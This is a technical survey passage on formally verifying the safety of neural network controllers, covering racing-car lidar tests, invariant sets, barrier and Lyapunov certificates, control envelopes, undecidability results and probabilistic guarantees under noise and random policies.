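The property was that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner. The starting positions covered a range 20 centimetres wide. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 controllers that used 21 rays, six with each of the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. Verisig verified seven of them, with the starting range split into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide. Each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours.

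With 41 rays, the analysis of two of the 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours, and with 61 rays no proof succeeded. The real scanner has 1,081 rays. The network accounted for about a tenth of the computing time and the car and laser model for the rest, so computing the network bounds faster would not have helped much on its own.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car ten times with each of the 12 controllers, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed. A reflected ray does not return to the scanner, so the car perceives a gap where there is a wall. The table combines their results by verdict:

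| Controllers | Runs without a crash, reflections covered | Runs without a crash, reflections exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One of the verified controllers crashed in all ten runs with the reflective surfaces exposed. The proof is still valid under its assumption that every ray reports the correct distance. Even with the surfaces covered, some rays failed and caused crashes.

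When no reflections occurred, the controllers that Verisig could not verify drove just as safely as those it verified. The counts reported by Ivanov and colleagues therefore support only the weaker conclusion that the laser model was fairly accurate in these conditions, not their claim that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving.

The difficulty of the proof was more informative than the verdict. With reflective surfaces exposed, the five controllers that Verisig verified in 0.5-centimetre pieces completed 45 of 50 runs safely, while the two that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces completed 2 of 20. A controller that reacts strongly to small changes in its input is harder to enclose, and it may also react badly to a missing ray. The training algorithm could also explain the difference, because TD3 produced the first five controllers and DDPG produced the other two.

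Simulations with five missing rays near the corner reproduced much of the real behavior, so Ivanov and colleagues could model the fault after seeing it, but they could not train a controller that withstood it. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the reflections as adversarial noise, a class of sensor error that the original proof left out.

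### Controllers that steer by camera

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that safety is difficult to define in terms of pixels, the input to a controller that steers by camera. The practical approach is to approximate the camera, as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues did with an image-generating network for the taxiing aircraft, so that the safety property can still refer to positions and speeds.

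Earlier image generators of this kind often take random numbers as an extra input, which makes their images more varied. In a proof, the tool has to account for every value of these numbers, including combinations that produce images no camera would record. Geng and colleagues instead train a generator whose only input is the physical state. The tool can then analyze the generator and the controller as one network.

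The generated image needs to be accurate mainly in the pixels that affect the controller's action. To find these pixels, Geng and colleagues cover small patches of the image and measure how much the action changes. Training gives these pixels more weight and also penalizes any difference between the actions for the real and generated images. Without this penalty, an image could look accurate and still make the controller behave differently. On Mountain Car, adding the penalty reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018.

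The tests covered a braking car in the CARLA driving simulator and three standard control problems. The computed range of the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that used random inputs. The image and controller networks caused most of the remaining excess.

As with the taxiing aircraft, the proof applies only to the generated images. In simulations from 20 starting states, the loop with generated images differed from the loop with original images by an average of 0.07 to 0.8 percent of the state range on the three control problems, and by 4.45 percent for the braking car. These are measured averages, but a proof about the original loop would require a guaranteed upper bound on the difference. The original images also came from simulators, so the tests did not include dirt on the lens, glare or unfamiliar surroundings.

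Each analysis also covers a short horizon of 20 control steps, which is two seconds for the braking car and 0.4 seconds for the cart-pole. In the cart-pole test, the pole only has to stay within 12 degrees of upright, a much easier requirement than the one in the competition's CartPole benchmark.

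## Proving safety for all time

Running the analysis for longer extends the proof to a later time, but that time is always finite. The constant-speed device that passed the five-second cruise control benchmark would have failed after 6.7 seconds. For any other horizon, one can construct a controller that passes but fails one step later. Proving safety for all time requires an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave. If this set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is always safe.

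### When a new enclosure fits inside an old one

Suppose a tool has computed enclosures E₀, E₁, …, Eₖ. The first contains the initial set, and each Eᵢ₊₁ contains the successors of all states in Eᵢ. If Eₖ lies inside some earlier enclosure Eⱼ, the tool can stop, because no trajectory will leave the union of E₀, …, Eₖ₋₁.

This follows by induction. Any state x in the union lies in some Eᵢ. If i < k − 1, the successor of x lies in Eᵢ₊₁, which is part of the union. If i = k − 1, the successor lies in Eₖ and therefore in Eⱼ, which is also part of the union. Every trajectory starts in E₀, so it stays in the union at every later step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the safety proof is complete.

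If the plant runs in continuous time, the tool must also check the states between control steps. It only has to do this up to step k, because a trajectory that is back in Eⱼ at step k spends the next period in states the tool already computed for the period after step j.

The argument requires the loop to follow the same rule at every step. A drone that tracks a moving reference point doesn't meet this condition, because the action it should take at a given position changes over time. Adding a clock to the state makes the rule constant, but a clock that keeps counting never returns to an earlier value, so no enclosure can fit inside an earlier one. Adding a clock therefore works only if the task repeats and the clock can restart.

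In the small loop, linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 map [−1, 1] into [−0.75, 0.75]. The new interval lies inside the old one, so this single step proves that x stays in [−1, 1] forever. Interval propagation gives [−1.5, 1.5], which doesn't prove this. Changing the starting interval doesn't help, because interval propagation turns any [−a, a] into [−1.5a, 1.5a]. If [−1, 1] is split at zero, however, the results for the two halves together cover exactly [−1, 1], which is enough to prove that x never leaves it.

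An enclosure can also be too tight when the tool is searching for an invariant set, although tighter is always better for a bounded horizon. From the starting interval [0.8, 1], only one neuron is active and the bounds are exact, so the tool computes [0.4, 0.5], then [0.2, 0.25], and so on. None of these intervals fits inside an earlier one, so the test never succeeds, even though x is shrinking toward zero. If the user deliberately enlarges the starting interval to [0, 1], the next set is [0, 0.5], which fits inside [0, 1], and the proof takes one step.

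Methods that bound several steps at once need care in choosing which set to compare later states with. For the cart with p⁺ = p + v and v⁺ = −0.5p, four steps multiply both variables by −0.25, so the square of starting states, [−1, 1] in each variable, returns to well inside itself. This proves that the position never exceeds 2, its largest value during those four steps. Comparing with the box around the states at step 2 instead of the initial set would not be valid, because that box contains states that no trajectory reaches at step 2, and the tool has never computed their successors.

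### An automatic search with template polyhedra

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) presented an automatic method based on this test. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) credits them with the first technique for verifying a neural controller over unbounded time.

Their controllers are ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions. The network has one output per action, and the largest output wins. The plant runs in discrete time. The method represents the reachable states as a union of template polyhedra, whose faces point in directions that the user fixes in advance. For each polyhedron P in the current set, each action a and each template direction d, it solves a mixed-integer program:

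maximize d·x⁺

subject to x ∈ P, x⁺ = f(x, a), and output a of the network at x being at least as large as every other output.

The answers for all directions bound one new polyhedron. The program encodes the ReLUs exactly, and a plant with several modes needs a separate program for each mode. For nonlinear equations, the method divides the range of the relevant variables into cells, uses interval arithmetic to bound the result in each cell, and adds integer variables that select the cell.

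After every step, the tool checks whether the newest set lies inside the union of all the earlier ones. This condition is easier to meet than lying inside a single earlier set, and the same proof applies. If the newest set touches the unsafe region, the tool stops without a verdict, and it may also run forever.

The choice of template often decides whether the search succeeds. In Bacci and colleagues' version of cruise control, the lead car drives at a steady 28 metres per second. Every tenth of a second, the network either accelerates or brakes the rear car at 1 metre per second squared, and the only unsafe event is a collision. A box bounds the two positions separately but not the distance between them, so it soon includes states in which the cars collide. An octagon also bounds sums and differences of pairs of variables, including this distance. But it still bounds the positions, which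 increase for as long as the cars drive, so no new set fits inside an old one. The template that worked bounds the distance, the relative speed, the lead car's speed and the rear car's acceleration, and leaves the positions unbounded.

For the cart-pole, the successful template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity that leaves out the cart's position. The pole has to stay within 12 degrees of upright. For the bouncing ball, the controller has to keep the ball bouncing by hitting it downward. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 32 each for the bouncing ball. The table gives the results with a limit of 300 seconds per network, and its averages cover only the successful proofs.

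| Problem | Template | Networks proved safe | Average steps until inclusion | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact measurements | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, errors up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
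| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

On the cart-pole with short steps, the tool proved safety for unlimited time after computing an average of 27 steps, or 0.027 seconds of motion. Boxes and octagons failed on every cart-pole network. Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler approach that analyzes the network alone to find the range of measurements for which each action is possible, and then ignores the network. This approach failed on every problem, for much the same reason that intervals fail on the small loop.

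Bacci and colleagues write that only a few of the cruise control networks "retained safety" once the measurements contained errors. But the method never proves a system unsafe, so it is undecided whether the other 17 networks are safe.

The cruise control results have a more serious problem. According to the article, the lead car starts between 40 and 50 metres, the controlled car starts between 0 and 10 metres, and the controlled car's speed is 36 metres per second. The cars can therefore start only 30 metres apart, with the gap closing at 8 metres per second. With braking of 1 metre per second squared, the controlled car needs eight seconds to match the lead car's speed, and the gap shrinks by 32 metres in that time, so every controller crashes from that starting state. Either one of the article's values is a misprint or the 20 proofs are wrong. The results for the ball and the cart-pole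 don't depend on these numbers.

Zhi and colleagues criticize Verisig and POLAR for covering only bounded time, yet they describe the method of Bacci and colleagues as linear over-approximation with an infinite horizon. The limit therefore applies to those two tools, not to linear over-approximation in general. The method of Bacci and colleagues encodes the network exactly, so "linear" refers to the flat faces of the sets, but the small loop shows that linear bounds on the network can also be enough to prove safety for all time. Taylor models do not rule out the inclusion test either, but they make it harder to apply, because comparing two curved sets takes more work than comparing the limits of two polyhedra with the same template.

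The main drawback of proving safety for all time is that the user must design the template, which requires knowing which quantities stay bounded, though one template worked for all the networks trained for the same problem. The published method also does not handle continuous time, continuous actions or smooth activations, all of which Verisig handles.

### Barrier certificates and k-induction

One can also propose an invariant set first and check it afterwards, without computing any sequence of reachable sets. A barrier certificate describes the set by a function B of the state. In the discrete-time form that Zhi and colleagues use, without noise, B must satisfy three conditions:

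B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x,

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x,

For every state x, B(g(x)) ≤ (1 − λ)B(x), where g(x) is the next state and λ is a constant with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

If B(x) ≤ 0, the third condition ensures that B(g(x)) ≤ 0 too, so a trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 keeps B ≤ 0 forever and never reaches an unsafe state. For the small loop with starting interval [−1, 1] and unsafe states x ≥ 1.2, the function B(x) = x² − 1 works with λ = 0.5. It is at most 0 on the starting interval and at least 0.44 on the unsafe states. The third condition becomes 0.25x² − 1 ≤ 0.5x² − 0.5, which holds for every x.

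Checking a given B requires only one control step, so no error accumulates. Finding B is harder. Zhi and colleagues represent it by a second neural network and train it on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space, and any violations it finds become new training data. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts the function or time runs out. A timeout doesn't show whether the system is safe, since the training may have missed a suitable function.

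When measurements had no noise, Zhi and colleagues found certificates for all four of their systems: a pendulum, a cart-pole, TORA and B1 (a small benchmark from the reachability literature). They report times only for the probabilistic certificates they use when measurements are noisy. Those took between 4 and 48 minutes each. Their definition of a certificate assumes that the state never leaves the bounded region where the conditions are checked. For a real plant, the user would have to prove that separately.

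Sometimes a simple function fails the third condition only because it looks one step ahead. The k-inductive form relaxes this. It requires B ≤ 0 at the start and for the next k − 1 steps, and then requires that any k consecutive states with B ≤ 0 lead to another one. To turn this into a single inequality, Zhi and colleagues look for constants τ₀, …, τₖ₋₁, none of them negative, such that

B(xₖ) ≤ τ₀B(x₀) + τ₁B(x₁) + … + τₖ₋₁B(xₖ₋₁)

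for every sequence of consecutive states x₀, …, xₖ.

The cart shows what this gains. Suppose positions beyond ±2 are unsafe, and try B = |p| − 2. This function fails the ordinary condition because it ignores the velocity: a cart at p = 2 with v = 1 moves to 3. But substituting the equations into one another gives

p₃ = 0.5p₁ − 0.5p₀.

If p₀ and p₁ are both within ±2, so is p₃, and the inequality holds with k = 3, τ₀ = τ₁ = 0.5 and τ₂ = 0. From the starting square, the first three positions are within ±1, ±2 and ±1.5, so the cart is safe forever. An ordinary barrier certificate for this cart would also have to involve the velocity.

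However, the verifier now has to bound k copies of the plant and network in a row, which brings back some of the accumulated error that barrier certificates otherwise avoid. Zhi and colleagues use k = 2.

### Lyapunov functions and invariant polytopes

A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the equilibrium x*, where the system should come to rest, positive everywhere else, and decreases at each step:

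V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ > 0.

This proves both that the system is safe and that it converges to x*. But it applies only to systems that are supposed to settle down, so it wouldn't work for the bouncing ball.

If V decreases throughout the set where V(x) < ρ, no trajectory can leave that set, since leaving would require V to increase. The user then has to choose ρ so that the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. Such a set usually has a curved boundary, whereas the verifier α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Demanding that V decrease everywhere in a surrounding box B would often fail even when V is a valid Lyapunov function on the smaller set. Li and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to prove, for every x in B, that

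V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

States outside the curved set satisfy this automatically. The requirement g(x) ∈ B prevents a trajectory from jumping out of the box to where the verifier has not checked V. The verifier bounds the plant, controller and V together and splits the box where necessary. For the small loop, V(x) = x² satisfies the condition with κ = 0.75, because each step halves x and so reduces V by three quarters.

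In continuous time, the verifier has to show that V's rate of change is negative, which also requires bounds on the gradient of V. Close to the equilibrium, both V and its rate of change approach zero, so even slightly loose bounds can fail to show that the rate is negative. Li and colleagues therefore leave out a small region around the equilibrium and prove that every trajectory enters this region and stays there. They also check that the motion points inward wherever the curved set meets the boundary of the box. These conditions apply to a controller that updates its action continuously. For a controller that holds each action for a time step, one would use the discrete-time version and bound the motion between steps separately.

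As with barrier certificates, most of the effort goes into finding the function. Li and colleagues note that training on counterexamples typically needs specially designed initial weights and can produce functions that are hard to verify. They recommend including the verifier's own bounds in the training objective, much as DiffReach includes the size of its enclosures. During training, the program splits the state space further wherever the bounds are still too loose. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, verifying a model trained this way was five times faster than verifying one trained on counterexamples.

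An invariant set can also be a polytope, which is a bounded set with flat faces. Checking one is straightforward: for each face, the tool computes how far the next state can lie in the direction that the face points, and compares this with the face's own limit. The cart shows why the shape matters. No box that contains its starting square is invariant, because a cart at the largest permitted position with positive velocity always moves further out. But the six-sided set

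|v| ≤ 1,  |1.5p + v| ≤ 2.5,  |p − v| ≤ 2.5

contains the square, and no trajectory can leave it. In this set, the position is at most 2, so |v⁺| = 0.5|p| is at most 1. The largest value of |1.5p⁺ + v⁺| = |p + 1.5v| is 2.5, and |p⁺ − v⁺| equals |1.5p + v|, which the second inequality already limits to 2.5.

For this cart, one can construct the polytope by following the corners of the square for a few steps. With a neural controller, a program could train the faces and the controller together, using a loss that measures how far each computed bound exceeds the limit for its face. The number of faces needed can grow quickly with the number of state variables, and each additional face adds a bound to compute.

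### Reusing a proof about permitted actions

Safety proofs already exist for many control problems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to reuse them for neural networks. The method starts from a control envelope, a set of rules that specifies which actions are permitted in each state but does not choose among them. With the help of a theorem prover, an engineer proves that any controller that follows these rules is safe for unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving facts about programs that interact with differential equations. The engineer must then check that the network follows the rules.

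Cruise control behind a car moving at constant speed is a simple case. Let d be the distance between the cars, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and b the strongest available braking. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by v²/(2b), so a natural invariant set consists of the states with d > v²/(2b) whenever v is positive. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other action only if the state will still be in the invariant set when the controller next acts, at most T seconds later. With v = 8 and b = 1, the required distance is the 32 metres missing from the starting states that Bacci and colleagues printed.

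A program then derives a formula for the permitted actions and uses an open-loop verifier to check whether the network's action satisfies it in every state of the invariant set. If it does, the proof for the envelope applies to the network. The method doesn't need a time horizon or repeated enclosures of the reachable states, because the proof in the logic already accounts for the differential equations. The proof holds in continuous time, and since it only requires the controller to act at least once every T seconds, it also covers small timing errors.

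Open-loop verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard form, but the query contains terms like v² and many combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Mosaic, that replaces each nonlinear term with linear pieces and divides the query into parts that an existing verifier can process. A reported violation may result only from this approximation. A ReLU network is linear on the region around the violation, so an exact solver can check the original formula there using only the few input variables. For the VerticalCAS benchmark, a straightforward rewriting could have produced 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

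VerticalCAS uses a different network depending on the advisory it gave last. Teuber and colleagues analyzed eight networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, using the envelope from earlier work. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each proof took about 20 minutes. For the other six, finding every region with a forbidden advisory took 3.7 to 5.5 hours and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions per network.

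An action outside the envelope need not cause an accident, because the rules may be stricter than necessary, but Teuber and colleagues traced violations to near mid-air collisions. In one, the network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend at least that fast, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two proofs also don't cover moments when the network gives no advisory, or intruders that climb or descend. A partial search with such intruders found violations for these two networks too.

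The method's main drawback is that someone has to design the envelope and prove it safe, and envelopes exist only for plants that engineers understand well. But one envelope can be used to verify any number of networks. For cruise control, verifying a network or listing all its violations took 47 to 300 seconds. Teuber and colleagues argue that tools based on repeated enclosures could not cover the whole invariant set in this way. At the set's edge, only a few actions are safe, and even the smallest overestimate in an enclosure extends beyond the set.

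### What no algorithm can do

Each of these searches can fail on a safe system, and better engineering cannot entirely prevent this, because reachability over unlimited time is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann's proof needs only a small network, with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The state consists of the current line of a program and the values of its two counters. One pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the plant copies the network's output into the next state. The problem is undecidable even with a single starting state. A single hidden layer is also enough if it is wide and the network may take seven passes per instruction.

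Safety is harder to establish than a violation. For plants that switch between linear rules, which can describe cruise control, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that exactly checks one step, then two, then three, and so on. It eventually finds a violation in any unsafe system but runs forever on a safe one. If a second procedure could eventually confirm the safety of every safe loop, running both side by side would always produce an answer, which contradicts the undecidability proof. Every sound method for unlimited time therefore leaves some safe loops unproved, whether it looks for polyhedra, barrier functions or envelopes.

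Limiting the analysis to a finite horizon avoids this result for linear plants, but not in general. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that with nonlinear equations of motion, safety over a bounded time is already undecidable, whatever the controller. Bounded-time tools are still useful, and searches for invariant sets can be too. Schilling and Zimmermann's networks are built to run programs, so we can't infer from their result how often a search will fail on a controller trained to balance a pole or follow a car.

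## Allowing for disturbances, sensor noise and random actions

Most of the proofs so far assume that the state determines the controller's action and that the plant follows its equations exactly. Real vehicles encounter wind gusts and have imprecise sensors, and some trained controllers choose their actions at random. Zhi and colleagues write that Verisig, POLAR and the method of Bacci and colleagues leave out perturbations because they "assume actions on states to be deterministic".

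The criticism is wrong about Bacci and colleagues, who also analyzed cruise control with measurement errors of up to 0.05, but it does apply to the loops that Verisig and POLAR analyze. Reachability analysis in general can account for disturbances and sensor errors with known limits by including them in its sets. But these sets contain no probabilities, which an engineer needs when noise often exceeds any useful limit or when the controller acts at random.

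### Bounded disturbances of the plant

Suppose wind shifts the state of the small loop by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step, so that x⁺ = x + u + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1. The state still determines the action, so this case does not even conflict with the assumption that Zhi and colleagues criticize. Linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 give

x⁺ ∈ 0.5x + [−0.25, 0.25] + [−0.1, 0.1], which lies within [−0.85, 0.85].

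The true set is [−0.6, 0.6]. No trajectory can leave [−1, 1] for disturbances of up to 0.5, but the linear bounds can prove this only for disturbances of up to 0.25.

The wind can change at every step, so an analysis over several steps needs a new variable for each one. After two steps of the exact loop, x₂ = 0.25x₀ + 0.5w₀ + w₁. Linear bounds remain practical with many such variables, because finding the largest value over a box only requires multiplying the absolute value of each coefficient by its variable's limit and adding the results. CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound tool of Akinwande and colleagues, has a separate disturbance variable at every step. Higher-degree polynomials are less practical because their number of coefficients grows much faster. With four state variables and fifty disturbances, a degree-4 polynomial has 424,270 coefficients, compared with 70 for the state variables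 alone. A Taylor model tool could instead move each disturbance into the remainder after its step, but the enclosure would be looser.

In the unicycle benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, the car's acceleration has an error of up to 0.0001. JuliaReach needs only one extra variable to model this error, because its proof covers only errors that stay constant during the run. This restriction matters most for controllers that overcorrect. If the controller in the small loop computed u = −1.5x, the next state would be −0.5x + w. Starting from zero, a constant disturbance of 0.1 never pushes the state beyond 0.1. A disturbance that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 produces states of 0.1, −0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2 in size. A proof for constant disturbances would therefore miss half of the range the state can cover.

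For the unicycle, the difference is probably tiny. Over ten seconds, an error this small changes the speed by at most 0.001 and the distance travelled by at most 0.005, even if the controller does not correct it. CLIPPER and CORA have also verified the benchmark with an error that can change at every step, though for an Euler model of the car.

A guarantee against every disturbance can be much stricter than ordinary conditions require. Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance to the engine's action in Mountain Car, where the action is −1, 0 or 1. They proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state with disturbances of up to 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car succeeded at any level below 0.5, so over-approximation may partly explain why the proven limit is lower. Random disturbances that averaged zero made no difference at any level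 they tested.

### Bounded sensor error

If a sensor error e means the controller receives y = x + e instead of the true state x, the same true state can lead to different actions. A set-based tool can handle this by enlarging the network's input set to include the possible errors, while still evolving the plant from the true state.

In the small loop, let x lie in [−1, 1] and let the error be at most 0.2. The measurement then lies in [−1.2, 1.2]. On this wider interval, linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 give u ∈ −0.5y + [−0.3, 0.3], so

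x⁺ ∈ 0.5x − 0.5e + [−0.3, 0.3], which lies within [−0.9, 0.9].

The state still cannot leave [−1, 1]. With errors of up to 0.4, however, the margin around the action grows to 0.35 and the enclosure grows to [−1.05, 1.05]. The proof then fails, even though the true reachable set is only [−0.7, 0.7].

The remedies from the noise-free case still work. Splitting the states at zero shrinks the enclosure to about [−0.86, 0.86], although it no longer makes the neurons stable, because a small positive state can produce a negative measurement. The user can also enlarge the starting interval to [−1.2, 1.2]. The computed next set is then the same interval, which proves that the state stays there forever. This is enough to prove safety if the unsafe states begin at 2.

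The limit on the error has to be realistic. This approach can handle an error of a few centimetres, but when a laser ray disappears into a reflective surface, as in the racing car experiments, the error can be many metres. An enclosure that allowed for such a large error could rarely be used to prove anything.

### A pilot with a choice of accelerations

In VerticalCAS, the uncertainty comes from the pilot. The network gives an advisory every second, and the pilot can usually follow it with any of three accelerations. The competition lets tools assume a fixed choice instead, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

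The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending. The vertical distance must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach analyzed both rules and agreed on every verdict:

| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration | Acceleration toward the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
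| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

A hand calculation shows why the rule matters at −22.5. If the network immediately outputs an instruction for the pilot to stop descending or to climb, the permitted upward accelerations are about 8.1, 9.4 and 10.7 feet per second squared. From an initial distance of 129 feet, the middle acceleration gives 111, 103 and 104 feet after one, two and three seconds. The weakest gives 111, 100 and 98 feet, which breaks the requirement. The same arithmetic reproduces all eight verdicts in the table.

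A violation under either rule is also a violation of the full benchmark, because the pilot can choose the accelerations that rule uses. But a safety proof under these rules does not prove the full benchmark safe. At −19.5, a pilot who mixes accelerations could reach altitudes and receive advisories that neither rule produces. A choice of three accelerations each second allows up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds.

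Reachability analysis can allow for disturbances, sensor noise and random actions by using sets that contain all their possible values. For example, when Julian and Kochenderfer introduced VerticalCAS in 2019, they let the pilot use any acceleration within the permitted range. They divided the states into 3.65 million cells and ran an exact solver for 175 processor-hours to find which advisories the networks could give in each cell. They then proved that the aircraft are always at least 100 feet apart vertically when they meet horizontally, provided that the intruder flies level and the encounter begins 40 seconds earlier with no advisory in force.

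This is consistent with the violations in the competition. In the −22.5 case, the vertical distance falls below 100 feet while the aircraft are still 22 seconds from meeting, so there is time to climb away.

The 2019 proof depends on the limits placed on the pilot. It fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity instead of a third. It also fails if the pilot may react up to three seconds late. The system can then reverse its advisory while the pilot is still following the previous one, and this can repeat until the aircraft nearly collide. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by preventing the system from reversing direction more than once.

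### Noise with a known distribution

An enclosure does not account for how likely each value within the limits is. Suppose the small loop starts at x = 1 and must be below 0.65 after one step, with sensor errors of up to 0.4. The next state lies in [0.3, 0.7], so a violation is possible. If all errors within the limit are equally likely, the probability of a violation is 12.5 percent. If the errors are nearly always close to zero, the probability may be one in a million, but the reachable set is the same.

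Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no bounded set contains every possible next state. A set-based proof can still be used to derive a probability. If the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.04, the proof for errors of up to 0.2 covers five standard deviations, and the probability that a single error is larger than that is about 0.00000057. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that any error exceeds 0.2 is at most 0.06 percent, so the state stays in [−1, 1] throughout with a probability of at least 99.94 percent.

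This works only if the proof tolerates errors much larger than the typical ones. The linear bounds above keep the state in [−1, 1] for errors of up to one third. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, almost 10 percent of them exceed that limit, and the guarantee is worthless after eleven steps. The calculation counts every large error as a failure, although the loop would recover from most of them. A better bound requires a method that tracks the probabilities.

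### Random policies and interval Markov models

Reinforcement learning often produces a policy that assigns a probability to each action and then samples one. For example, the controller in the small loop might choose u = −0.5x with probability 0.9 and u = 0.5x with probability 0.1. Starting from x = 1, choosing u = 0.5x twice in a row brings the state to 2.25, past a safety limit of 2. This has a probability of 1 percent, but a reachable set shows only that it is possible.

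Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper bound on such probabilities for ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions. They group the continuous states into polyhedra. Within one polyhedron, the network may give an action different probabilities at different states, so they compute a range for each. A mixed-integer solver finds the lowest and highest score the network gives each action. The highest probability of an action then combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of the others. (The printed formula uses 1 minus those lowest scores, presumably a misprint, because the result would not always be an upper bound.)

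The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transitions have ranges of probabilities. The analysis uses the worst value in every range. If the probability of a wrong action in the small loop varied between 5 and 20 percent, the analysis would use 20 percent at both steps, which gives a failure probability of at most 4 percent.

This bound is useless when the ranges are wide, so the method splits a polyhedron until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount within a piece. It samples 1,000 states, finds the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely, and repeats. To save time, it can merge a new polyhedron into an earlier one that contains it. The table gives some of the results.

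| Problem | Steps | Shape | Merging | Failure probability at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

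The three bouncing ball results are for the same problem. The octagons prove that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the looseness of the model. The method gives no lower bound that would reveal this.

The horizons are also very short, typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could analyze within three hours. For cruise control, the short horizon makes the low failure probability misleading. As in the earlier version of this benchmark, the printed starting states include some from which no controller can avoid a crash. If the cars start 3 metres apart with the gap closing at 4 metres per second, they collide after about 0.84 seconds even under full braking. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the earlier version, the crash comes at the ninth step, but the analysis stops at the seventh.

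The policy is the only source of randomness in these models. Bacci and Parker leave out sensor noise and disturbances to the plant, though they say the model could easily include other random events with a finite number of outcomes. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes an approach without a time limit that queries the trained policy and builds the Markov chain resulting from its choices. Every state can be queried when the model has a manageable number of them, but for a continuous plant the user must first divide the states into cells.

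### Barrier functions that bound a probability

A barrier certificate can avoid both the grouping of states and the short horizon. Without noise, the certificate has to keep every trajectory on the safe side. To bound a probability, it only has to behave well on average. UniQQ, the tool of Zhi and colleagues, searches for a function B that satisfies four conditions:

B(x) ≥ 0 for every state,

B(x) ≤ ε for every starting state,

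B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state,

the average of B over the possible next states is at most B(x), for every state that is not unsafe.

The probability of staying safe forever from a starting state x₀ is then at least 1 − B(x₀). A function like B, whose expected value never increases from one step to the next, is called a supermartingale. The same reasoning shows that a gambler who starts with 5 dollars, plays games with no advantage and cannot go into debt has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 100 dollars.

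In the small loop with random actions, B(x) = (x/2)⁴ satisfies the conditions if the unsafe states are those at least 2 away from zero. A correct action multiplies B by 0.5⁴ and a wrong one by 1.5⁴, so on average B is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.0625 + 0.1 × 5.0625, or about 0.56. Since B(1) = 1/16, a loop that starts at x = 1 stays safe forever with probability at least 93.75 percent. The true probability is almost 99 percent.

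UniQQ applies this idea to sensor noise. At each step it draws an error from a known distribution and adds it to the state the network receives, while the plant evolves from the true state. The method assumes that the plant and network are Lipschitz continuous, that the state stays in a bounded region, and that the noise is either bounded or independent in each variable.

The tool first tries to prove almost-sure safety, which requires the ordinary barrier condition to hold for every possible error, whatever the distribution. Set-based tools treat bounded sensor error in the same worst-case way. In the small loop with errors of up to 0.4, for example, B(x) = x² − 1 still satisfies the barrier condition with λ = 0.3.

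If that search fails, UniQQ looks for bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. When the lower bound is too close to zero to be useful, it turns to a finite horizon and lets the average of B rise by up to c per step. If B is at least λ on the unsafe states, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

1 − (B(x₀) + cT)/λ.

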